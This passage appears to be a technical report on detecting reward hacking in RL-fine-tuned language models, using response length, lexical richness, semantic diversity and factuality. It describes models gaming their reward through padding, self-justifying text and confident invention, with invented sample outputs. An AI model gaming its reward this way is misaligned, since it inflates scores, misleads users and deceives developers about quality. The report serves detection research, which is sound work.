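# Detecting reward hacking in RL-tuned language models from length, factuality, semantic diversity and lexical richness

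## Reward hacking after RL fine-tuning, and how outputs are compared

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the last stages of training for most large language models, which by then already write fluent text. During RL, the model answers many prompts, a scoring procedure grades each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model can score higher after training even though its answers are no better, or are worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

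The direct way to check for it is to have people, or an evaluation that one has reason to trust, grade many answers. That is slow and expensive. Developers therefore also watch cheaper statistics of the outputs: how long the answers are, how varied their vocabulary is, how much several answers to one question differ in meaning, what share of their claims is true. A statistic of this kind is a *proxy*, because it stands in for a quality that is costly to measure. The score that RL maximises is the *training reward*. (Many papers call that score the "proxy reward", which invites confusion with proxies in the first sense.)

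### The training loop

The model under training is the *policy*, and a saved copy of it at some step is a *checkpoint*. The policy's answers can be graded in several ways. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. A language model acting as a *judge* can replace the people. When a question has a definite answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with a key or run its code against tests. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a judge to check one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward from a rubric as a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

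Whatever the source of the reward $r$, the standard objective has the same form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the *starting model* (the model before RL). The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a lower $\beta$ lets high-reward answers take up still more of the probability, which reduces variety. Some recent training recipes drop the penalty.

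Two algorithms recur in the literature, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with its group. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a judge gives four answers the scores 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable. It would do the same if the first answer got its 8 for being the longest. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when all the answers in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero and their rewards don't change the policy, even if every answer was wrong.

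PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own signal. GRPO applies the answer's single advantage to every token in it, regardless of what that token contributed. *FIPO* (2026) stresses this difference. When a padded answer scores well under GRPO, the padding therefore gets the same credit as the sentence that answered the question.

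### What counts as reward hacking

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the extra score a judge systematically gives for features such as length, flattery or a favoured format. Reward hacking occurs when average bias grows over training while average true quality stalls or falls. Suppose the mean score rises from 6.0 to 7.5. Quality may have fallen from 5.5 to 5.3 while bias rose from 0.5 to 2.2, but the training log records only the mean score.

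It matters whether a checker's errors are bias or noise because a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty answer checkers, collects evidence for this. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic, the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Noise can also ruin training (Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped), but a small bias that the policy can learn to trigger can do more damage than a lot of noise.

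Definitions of reward hacking differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, cites an older formal definition under which optimising the reward must strictly lower true performance, so a stall would not count. The three-part definition includes stalls but excludes runs in which quality and bias both rise, even though part of the gain in score is spurious. Developers also partly choose what counts as "true quality". Gupta and Joshi observe that if developers care about valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through faulty steps is already an error by the checker.

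Nobody observes true quality directly, which is the larger practical difficulty. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a known bias in a judge and tracking it separately. In an ordinary training run, however, the bias is unknown, so developers have to look for its traces in the outputs.

### Four failures

*Length hacking* means gaining reward by changing how long answers are rather than how good they are. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues, human raters tend to take length for thoroughness, and a reward model fitted to their choices picks up the same preference. An invented example, on when water boils at sea level:

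When asked at what temperature water boils, a model might answer "At 100 °C." before RL fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it might answer "Great question! Boiling is a fascinating process, and at sea level, under normal air pressure, water reaches its boiling point at 100 °C, the temperature at which it boils."

In *mode collapse*, repeated samples for one prompt become nearly the same answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presented this as a general effect of RL. Newer work on fine-tuning is more guarded: *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction depends on the model and dataset, and that some models are more varied than they should be, though its own experiments concern supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Two invented samples for the prompt "Suggest a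 name for a bakery":

> First sample: "The Golden Crust."  
> Second sample: "Golden Crust Bakery."

*Template collapse* is sameness across prompts: outputs for different prompts follow one pattern and depend little on what the prompt was. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, coined the term for agents, models that act over several turns, whose reasoning still varied from sample to sample but no longer responded to the task. Invented opening lines for two unrelated prompts:

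> On a leaking tap: "Let me identify the key factors, weigh the options and choose the best next step."  
> On a chess endgame: "I'll list the main factors, compare my options and then pick the best step."

*Loss of truthfulness* means that the model asserts things it has no grounds to believe where it once admitted uncertainty. If the scorer pays for answers that look well reasoned, a confident invention earns more than "I don't know". An invented case, on who designed a bridge in a small village:

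> Before RL: "I don't know who designed it."  
> After RL: "The engineer Anton Verhulme designed it in 1911, after the flood."

### Comparing a checkpoint with its starting model

Every one of these failures is a difference between two sets of outputs, so the comparison has to hold everything else fixed. Two studies from 2026 show what that takes in practice, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

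All models answer the same prompts, which should not appear in the training data. Karouzos and colleagues searched for 13-word overlaps between the training sets and their 15 evaluation tasks. Nine tasks had an overlap of 2% or less, and six had between 7% and 30%. They kept and flagged those six, and found the same patterns on them as on the other nine.

The baseline has to be the model immediately before RL. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, an open family of models, through each stage of training. In the models trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the original model's diversity of meaning, preference training then removed another 4 points, and RL restored about 4 points. Comparing only the first and last models would wrongly attribute to RL a loss that happened during supervised fine-tuning.

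A model's *temperature* controls how often it picks less probable words. Lowering it makes samples more alike, so a careless change of temperature can look like mode collapse. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. This isolates the effect of the weights, but it runs the base model outside its recommended setting. A cap on answer length can also distort a comparison, because it hides growth in whichever model reaches it more often. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a cap of 4,000 tokens cut off at most 4.3% of answers in any setting. Prompt formatting can cause problems too. Cheng and colleagues' base models often returned nothing when a coding prompt ended with a closing code delimiter, so the researchers had to remove those delimiters by hand.

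Each prompt also needs several samples. Although one answer per prompt is enough to estimate length, it cannot reveal mode collapse, because each collapsed answer may be good on its own. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that any metric that scores outputs one at a time has this limitation. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, and Cheng and colleagues drew 100 for each of 100 prompts per task.

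That makes 10,000 answers per model and task, but they are not independent observations, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to one prompt. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight answers with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

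The *bootstrap* deals with this by resampling prompts instead of answers:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Bring along all the answers to each drawn prompt, from the starting model and the checkpoint alike.
3. Compute the statistic for both models and take the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

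Cheng and colleagues computed their standard errors from 2,000 resamples. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses 4,000, and each resample contains the same questions for every system, so no system gets easier questions by chance. When many prompts come from a few sentence patterns, the patterns should be resampled first, then the items within them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does this, but it also reports a simpler interval because it has only three or four patterns to draw from.

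Adding prompts reduces error more than adding samples per prompt. Cheng and colleagues derive an error bound for their own measure of uncertainty that shrinks with $\sqrt{1/P + 1/(PM)}$ for $P$ prompts and $M$ samples per prompt. At 100 prompts, increasing the samples per prompt from 16 to 100 reduces this term by less than 3%, while doubling the number of prompts reduces it by 29%.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much the result would vary with new prompts of the same kind, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) states that such an interval does not extend to other datasets. It also does not show whether a second RL run would produce the same result.

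### A changed statistic is a symptom

If the interval is narrow and far from zero, the outputs have changed, as developers intend when they run RL. Wang, Gui and colleagues note that entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's output is, may fall simply because the model has become more specialised and more confident at its task.

In the Olmo 3 results, 16 stories that the base model wrote for one prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones by a standard measure of variety. After the full course of training, the figure was about 2.6. Yet a judge model preferred the later stories in more than 97% of comparisons. That preference rate is somewhat suspect because the judge was itself a language model, the base model was a weak opponent, and comparing one story from each model doesn't reveal that the trained model's other 15 are much the same. Still, the fall in variety did not mean that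 each story got worse.

Where answers could be checked, Karouzos and colleagues also recomputed diversity on the correct answers alone. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the diversity loss remained, compared with 38% on short Python problems. The rest of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing, which is desirable.

Whether a model appears more or less varied after tuning can also depend on the statistic used. Cheng and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B on story writing. The effective number of choices at each word was 75% lower in the tuned version, but total uncertainty over the whole story was 29% higher. Total uncertainty rose because it accumulates over the length of the answer and includes uncertainty about where the answer will stop.

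A proxy such as length has to be interpreted alongside a measure of quality. If answers double in length and accuracy on held-out problems rises from 60% to 72%, the extra text may well be useful reasoning. If accuracy stays at 60% while the training reward rises, the pattern fits length hacking. The quality measure also must not share the reward's bias. If the judge that supplied the reward also grades the final answers, its bias toward long answers inflates both scores, and the hacked model appears to have improved.

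## Response length

Length is the easiest of these statistics to collect, since RL software already counts generated tokens. Interpreting it takes more care, since answers may get longer because padding raises the reward or because the model has learned to check its work, and some kinds of reward hacking make answers shorter.

### What to record

Reports usually give the mean number of tokens per answer, but a few extreme answers can dominate it. If nine answers have 200 tokens each and a tenth has 4,000, the mean is 580 and the median is 200. When the mean rises and the median stays flat, a minority of answers has probably become much longer, and it makes sense to read those before looking for general padding. Interpreting vocabulary statistics also requires token counts, because many of these statistics change with text length alone.

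A cap on answer length hides growth, so the share of answers that reach the cap should be reported with the mean length. As that share grows, the spread of lengths also shrinks. Cut-off answers lower accuracy too, because a checker finds no final answer in them. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) treat the share of completed answers as a critical quality indicator. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, they tracked it in several RL runs on mathematics. In runs that encouraged longer answers, it tended to fall as length grew, and accuracy usually fell too.

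The spread of response lengths, usually measured by the standard deviation, reflects both differences between prompts, some of which call for longer answers, and differences among answers to the same prompt. The total variance is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' mean lengths. Only the within-prompt part reflects how much the policy varies its approach to a given question. If the prompts call for anything from one-line facts to essays, that part can collapse while the total hardly changes.

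The correlation between reward and length also has to be computed within each prompt. Hard mathematics problems get long answers and low rewards, so a correlation over all answers can be negative even if longer answers score higher on every problem. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by correlating length with reward across eight answers to each prompt, then averaging over prompts.

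Under GRPO this correlation has a direct meaning. Let $z_i$ be the length of answer $i$, standardised within its group just as the advantage $A_i$ standardises its reward. The correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, z_i$$

The correlation measures how closely the signal that drives the update follows length. If the four answers that scored 8, 6, 6 and 4 in the earlier example have 120, 90, 80 and 50 tokens, the correlation is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

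### How much of the reward gain remains at equal length

Singhal and colleagues ran the best-known test of length hacking in 2023, on Llama-7B, a small model by present standards. They trained it with PPO in three settings, each with different preference data. WebGPT used people's choices between long answers to open questions, Stack used upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD used better and worse replies that a model had written by following different instructions. Reward and length both rose in all three settings. The researchers wanted to know how much reward would have risen among answers of similar length.

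To find out, they sorted the answers from before and after RL by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the starting model's mean reward from the trained model's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers from both models, to get the *non-length reward gain*. Dividing this by the total reward gain gives the share of the improvement that doesn't depend on changes in answer length.

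The weighting makes the accounts balance. Let bucket $b$ hold a share $p_b$ of the answers before RL and $q_b$ after it, with mean rewards $r_b$ and $s_b$. With equal numbers of answers from the two models, the total gain splits exactly into two sums:

$$\Delta R = \sum_b \frac{p_b+q_b}{2}\,(s_b-r_b)\;+\;\sum_b \frac{r_b+s_b}{2}\,(q_b-p_b)$$

The left-hand sum is the non-length gain. The other is the gain from moving answers between buckets.

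In an example with two length buckets, short answers score 0.20 on average before training and 0.25 after, long answers score 0.80 before and 0.85 after, and the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%. The mean reward rises from 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32 to 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.73, a gain of 0.41. Within each bucket the gain is only 0.05, so about 12% of the improvement is not due to length. The remaining 0.36 comes from writing long answers more often.

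Singhal and colleagues found the following (their percentages differ slightly from what the rounded gains would give):

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

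The share that remains is smaller when the correlation is stronger. Three settings are too few to establish a rule, but this order is expected, and the correlation can be measured before RL begins.

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is fragile. A bucket that holds answers from only one of the two models contributes no difference, and on WebGPT and Stack the lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped, so the figure rests on the unusual answers that fell in shared buckets. Singhal and colleagues recognized this and repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which held the WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The shares became 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%, and most of the WebGPT reward gain still went with length. Anyone using the test should report how many answers fall in shared buckets. The Stack figure may overstate the gain unrelated to length, because the starting model's answers were already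 close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

A gain from moving between buckets is not automatically a hack, since the longer answers may have been better. Singhal and colleagues approached this by discarding the reward model altogether and training on length alone, with the reward

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which peaks at a target length $L$. A panel of twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared the results with the starting model's answers. On WebGPT the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On Stack it won 59% against 58%, and on RLCD 64% against 63%. Judged this way, a reward model fitted to thousands of preferences had added almost nothing to a token counter.

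Other results in the same experiment suggest that the annotators weren't judging by length alone. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than length-only training did on WebGPT (141 tokens against 118) and on RLCD (117 against 98), yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Length-only training without a KL penalty produced even longer answers on both datasets but won only 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevented repetitive filler, so the policy could reach its target length only by writing more descriptively. If so, part of the improvement was real even though the reward measured only length, but they had no human ratings to test this.

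They also tried to reduce the correlation by removing preference pairs until longer and shorter winners balanced out. On WebGPT this lowered it from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. A low correlation is therefore not evidence that a reward measures quality. On Stack, where there was apparently more to learn besides length, training on the balanced reward shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the simulated annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's 257-token answers 57% of the time.

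### Comparing quality at equal length

The bucket test examines the training reward, which is the very thing under suspicion, and many separate judges share its preference for long answers. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) handles this by never comparing scores without lengths. GPT-4 compares each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts, in both orders, and the outcome is a win score:

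$$50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

A win score of 50 means parity. A chart plots each checkpoint's win score against its mean response length, and the best scores at each length form a frontier. A method that gains only by writing more moves right along the frontier, whereas a better method has a higher frontier, meaning higher win scores at the same length.

*ODIN* tests a reward model with two outputs. One is trained to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and RL then uses only the uncorrelated one. Its frontier was above the ordinary reward model's wherever answers averaged 210 tokens or more (the starting model's averaged 220). A frontier drawn through the best of many noisy points rises as points are added, which favors the method with more runs. The baseline had more runs, as well as more tuning and extra tricks such as a length penalty,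 so *ODIN*'s better result is more believable. Eight students also compared answers from pairs of checkpoints with similar average lengths. They preferred *ODIN*'s answers in every comparison, by a wider margin at greater lengths.

Few developers can afford dozens of runs, but they can apply the same idea to a single run by plotting several of its checkpoints or by asking people to compare answers of similar length.

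*ODIN* also suggests that a reward can favor longer answers even when its correlation with length is near zero. The reward it used for RL had a correlation with length of only −0.03 on test data, but it agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers and just 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model agreed with them 86.8% and 39.3% of the time, respectively. One possible explanation is that *ODIN* computes the correlation over a batch of mixed prompts, which can hide a remaining preference between answers to the same prompt. Splitting accuracy by which answer was longer reveals this preference and takes a few lines of code.

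A *length-controlled win rate* compresses the comparison into one number. It estimates how often a judge would have preferred the new model if its answers had been as long as the old model's. A logistic regression can supply such an estimate, with $\Delta\ell$ as the difference in length:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = a + b\,\Delta\ell$$

Suppose the fit gives $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ per 100 tokens, and the new answers are 100 tokens longer. The predicted win rate is then 73%, and setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero lowers it to 55%. This correction assumes that $b$ is pure bias. If the extra 100 tokens contained something the reader needed, 55% is too low. The correction also has the same overlap problem as the bucket test, because when every new answer is much longer, the value at equal length is an extrapolation.

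In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on preference labels from several reward models, without RL. They report win rates with and without length control on a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark judged by GPT-4. Adding a simple length penalty to the reward model raised the raw win rate from 61.7% to 62.9% but lowered the length-controlled one from 58.6% to 57.7%. Differences this small could well be noise, which is a reason to publish both figures with intervals rather than trust either. Their own method beat the reward model with and without the penalty by several points on both win rates, while its answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254.

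That method starts by fitting a curve to a reward model's scores as a function of length. The curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases turned slightly downward. A policy whose answers have already grown past the steep part will therefore show little correlation between reward and length, although much of its earlier reward came from length, so monitoring requires a record of the correlation at the starting model. The bucket test works better here because it assumes no particular shape. Zhao and colleagues also concede that human preferences may depend on length, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

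### Lengthening built into GRPO

Answers can lengthen even when the reward is indifferent to length. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, write out the standard GRPO objective, which averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, each token of answer $i$ carries the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{G\,|o_i|}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the answer's length. Consider two wrong answers with an advantage of −1, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Each token of the short answer receives ten times as much discouragement as each token of the long one. For correct answers the same division favours brevity, because the short ones get the stronger push per token. The formula therefore suggests that training will leave right answers concise and let wrong ones grow.

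DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so every token with the same advantage has the same weight, whichever answer it belongs to. In the example, the 1,000-token mistake counts ten times as much in total as the 100-token one.

Looking for this effect requires recording the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. A gap between them is not enough, because hard problems draw answers that are both long and wrong. Chen and colleagues measured three models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's worked solutions. On 500 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,295 tokens when it was right and 14,442 when it was wrong, even though it had not yet had any RL of its own. A gap that widens during RL on the same questions would fit the formula. Rerunning a short stretch of training with the other normalisation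 would test the cause directly.

### Padding, shrinking and uniform length

Sometimes much of the extra length comes from a recognisable part of the answer. Jia and colleagues trained a base model to write creatively in Chinese and observed that models like theirs tend to append explanations of how well the text meets the request, even when it doesn't. With an ordinary reward model and GRPO, answers averaged 1,872 in length, of which 417 was this self-justification. With their own system, in which a judge compares pairs of answers and explains its verdict, answers averaged 1,292, of which 58 was self-justification. Self-justification therefore accounts for more than 60% of the difference in length. This is much stronger evidence of hacking than the total lengths, because readers who want a short story haven't asked for a justification of it.

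The policy trained with the ordinary reward model also scored higher on a public writing benchmark (8.87 against 8.29), even though Jia and colleagues saw its answers degenerate into gibberish. It scored lower (2.83 against 3.84) on their own test set, which they graded with a scorer that they say agrees closely with human ratings. The comparison changes both the reward and the training algorithm, so it doesn't show which of them prevented the padding.

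A different reward can make responses shorter. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write synthetic biology abstracts that match eight specified attributes, such as the organism, the type of experiment and the scale of the study. Another model extracted the attributes from each text, and the reward was the fraction that matched. Real abstracts in the dataset average about 300 tokens, but PPO taught the model to write one-sentence summaries. One example in the paper, on memory in fruit flies, matches all eight attributes in 16 words.

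No rubric item required the text to be a full abstract, and one of the eight items required that no specific disease be mentioned, which a very short text satisfies by omission. A monitor that checked only for longer answers would have missed this failure. Hu and colleagues did have a suitable warning, because MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of texts resembles a reference collection, fell sharply as the reward rose. They largely fixed the problem by mixing in supervised training on the model's own best earlier outputs, which kept the texts close to the original style.

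In other runs, the spread of response lengths changes. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared RL without answer keys, in which the policy is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, with a run that had the true answers. Early on, the standard deviation of length was similar in the two runs. Midway through training, it shrank to 400–650 tokens in the run without answer keys, while it stayed between 800 and 1,500 in the other. Pass@k declined in the run without answer keys only after this narrowing. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, so it falls when all the attempts are alike. Li and colleagues think that repeatedly reinforcing the majority's approach had turned varied solutions into rigid templates.

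A signal that appears before the decline would be valuable, but this is only one comparison, and the two runs differed in the quality of their rewards, which could have caused both the shrinking spread and the later decline. A narrow spread can also be harmless if the policy has settled on a good method, and many answers reaching the length limit would narrow the spread artificially. Li and colleagues later added a small bonus for answers of unusual length on problems where the majority was large. Once a run includes such a bonus, the spread of lengths no longer works as a warning, because the policy can vary its length without varying its reasoning.

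### When longer reasoning is a real gain

On problems with checkable answers, responses often grow longer as a model really improves. Chen and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Its accuracy rose from 2.08% to 37.08% as its responses lengthened and included more checking and reconsideration. AIME has only 30 problems a year, but a rise of 35 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance.

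The same researchers then tested whether length itself improves reasoning by adding a bonus for it. Each answer scored 1 if correct or −1 if wrong, plus its length as a fraction of the maximum, so a wrong answer could never outscore a right one. Answers grew faster than under any other method they tried, but accuracy suffered. They conclude that longer answers result from better reasoning rather than cause it.

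The way GRPO standardises rewards may explain how such a small bonus could do harm. For example, four wrong answers of 2,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, with a maximum of 10,000, all score −1 without the bonus, so their advantages are zero. With the bonus they score −0.8, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.4, and standardising gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then favours longer wrong answers as strongly as it would if the bonus were much larger. It also favours longer answers in groups where every answer is correct.

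This outcome seems to conflict with the results of Singhal and colleagues, whose length-only reward improved win rates, but the experiments differ in two important ways. Singhal and colleagues set a target length and penalised answers that exceeded it, while the mathematics bonus kept growing up to the length limit, where answers fail because they are cut off before they finish. They also measured preference, which more descriptive writing can improve, whereas description does not raise the score from a mathematics checker.

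Real improvement also does not require longer answers. Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions, and its AIME accuracy rose from 28.67% to 39.33% while its answers became slightly shorter, perhaps because it dropped redundant steps it had learned by imitation. Longer answers can also be less accurate. In their supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, one set of example solutions lengthened answers on the 500 competition problems from 630 tokens to 1,151 and cut accuracy from 47% to 20%. Another set lengthened them to 5,078 tokens and raised accuracy to 83%.

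Even when held-out accuracy rises along with length, the extra tokens may not have been necessary. One can test this by giving the starting model as many tokens per question as the checkpoint uses. Suppose the starting model gets 50% right with 1,000 tokens per answer and the checkpoint gets 60% with 4,000. The starting model can then answer each question four times, with the most common answer taken as its final one. If it also reaches 60%, the checkpoint's accuracy is real, but the longer answers learned through RL improve accuracy no more than repeated sampling does.

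Another test is to interrupt the checkpoint's reasoning at a quarter, half and three quarters of its length and require an answer each time. If accuracy at the halfway point equals accuracy at the end, the second half of the reasoning did not improve accuracy. Lower accuracy after an interruption is harder to interpret, because the interruption puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, which could itself reduce accuracy.

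Question difficulty confounds comparisons of long and short answers from a single checkpoint, so the comparison must be between answers to the same question. Even then, an answer may be long because the attempt was going badly.

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the practical test is to delete the passages that RL seems to have added, such as the closing self-justifications in Jia and colleagues' stories, and ask readers what they miss. If the shortened answer still does everything the prompt requested, the deleted text was padding, regardless of how the judge scored it.

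## Lexical richness and repetition

A token count measures how much an answer has grown, but not whether the new text adds anything. Padding is often repetitive, and both repetition and *lexical richness*, the variety of a text's vocabulary, are easy to measure. The measures need no reference answers or judge, so developers can run them on every checkpoint. But they are easy to misread, mostly because nearly all of them change with length.

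### Measuring a single text

Here is an invented answer to a question about a dripping tap:

> Close the valve and check the washer. If it is worn, replace it. Open the valve and check the tap.

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, it has 20 words, 13 of them different. The *type-token ratio* is the number of different words divided by the total number, so here it is 13/20 = 0.65.

The *moving-average type-token ratio* (MATTR) computes the same ratio inside a window of fixed size, slides the window along one word at a time and averages the results. Windows of 50 or 100 words are common. With a window of 10 words, the passage has 11 windows, which contain 9 different words on average, so its MATTR is 0.90.

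MTLD (the measure of textual lexical diversity) is the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72:

1. Read from the start and update the ratio at each word. In the passage it first drops below 0.72 at the 17th word, where it is 12/17 = 0.71.
2. Count one segment and start afresh at the next word.
3. Count any words left at the end as a fraction of a segment, (1 − ratio)/(1 − 0.72). The last three words of the passage all differ, so their ratio is 1 and the fraction is zero.
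4. Divide the number of words by the number of segments, which gives 20/1 = 20. Then do the same from the end backwards and average the two values. Backwards, the passage also gives 20.

*Distinct-n* extends the type-token ratio to sequences of $n$ words, called n-grams. The passage has 19 two-word sequences, 15 of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.79. It has 18 three-word sequences, 15 of them different, so distinct-3 is 0.83. The *n-gram repetition rate* is usually 1 − distinct-n, the share of sequences that repeat an earlier one. For three-word sequences, this is 3/18 = 0.17. Some programs instead count every occurrence of a sequence that appears more than once, which gives 6/18 = 0.33, so a repetition rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

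The *longest repeated substring* is the longest stretch of text that occurs at least twice. In the passage it is "the valve and check the", which is five words, or 25% of the text. The two copies start 13 words apart, so no ten-word window contains both. This is partly why MATTR is so high, since a moving window doesn't capture repetition over a distance greater than its own size.

### Measuring a set of outputs

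A policy's answers can each be free of repetition and still be almost identical to one another. Distinct-n detects this if it is computed on all the answers joined into one text, but not if it is computed on each answer and averaged. If a policy gives the tap answer 16 times, the average distinct-2 is still 0.79. The joined text contains only 16 different two-word sequences out of 319, so its distinct-2 is 0.05.

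*Self-BLEU* adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many sequences of one to four words a text shares with a reference text. It scores each output using the other outputs as references, then averages the scores. Higher values mean more similar outputs. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs, so 500 outputs make 124,750 pairs.

*Self-repetition* counts four-word sequences that recur in other outputs. For an output $d$ with $k$ such sequences,

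$$\mathrm{SRS}(d) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} N_i\Big)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of other outputs that contain sequence $i$. The score of the set is the average over its outputs. Suppose 100 answers open with the same seven-word sentence and share nothing else. Seven words make four sequences, each of which occurs in 99 other answers, so the sum is 396 and every answer scores 5.98 with natural logarithms. With 1,000 such answers the score would be 8.29, although the habit is the same. Both models must therefore supply the same number of outputs.

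In this report, the *compression ratio* is the size of a file containing all the outputs divided by its size after compression with gzip, a standard program that replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. A file that shrinks from 100 kilobytes to 25 has a ratio of 4, and a higher ratio means more repetition. Other papers sometimes divide the compressed size by the original size, so a higher ratio means less repetition, and the two definitions sometimes appear in the same paper. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) describes the ratio in words as compressed size over original size, but its equation and tables use original over compressed.

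gzip can only refer back about 32 kilobytes, roughly 5,500 English words. In a file of 1,000-word stories, it will find a phrase that recurs in the next story but not one that recurs ten stories later. The order of the outputs therefore matters and should be the same for both models. To look for mode collapse, it makes sense to put all the samples for one prompt next to each other.

The usual bootstrap also fails for these measures of concatenated outputs. If one draws 100 prompts from 100 with replacement, about 37 draws repeat an earlier prompt, so the same outputs enter the file more than once and gzip compresses repetition that the policy never produced. For repetition among samples from a single prompt, one can compute the measure separately for each prompt and resample the scores. For repetition across prompts, one can repeatedly draw half of the prompts without replacement and see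 how much the result varies, though this gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

### The effect of length

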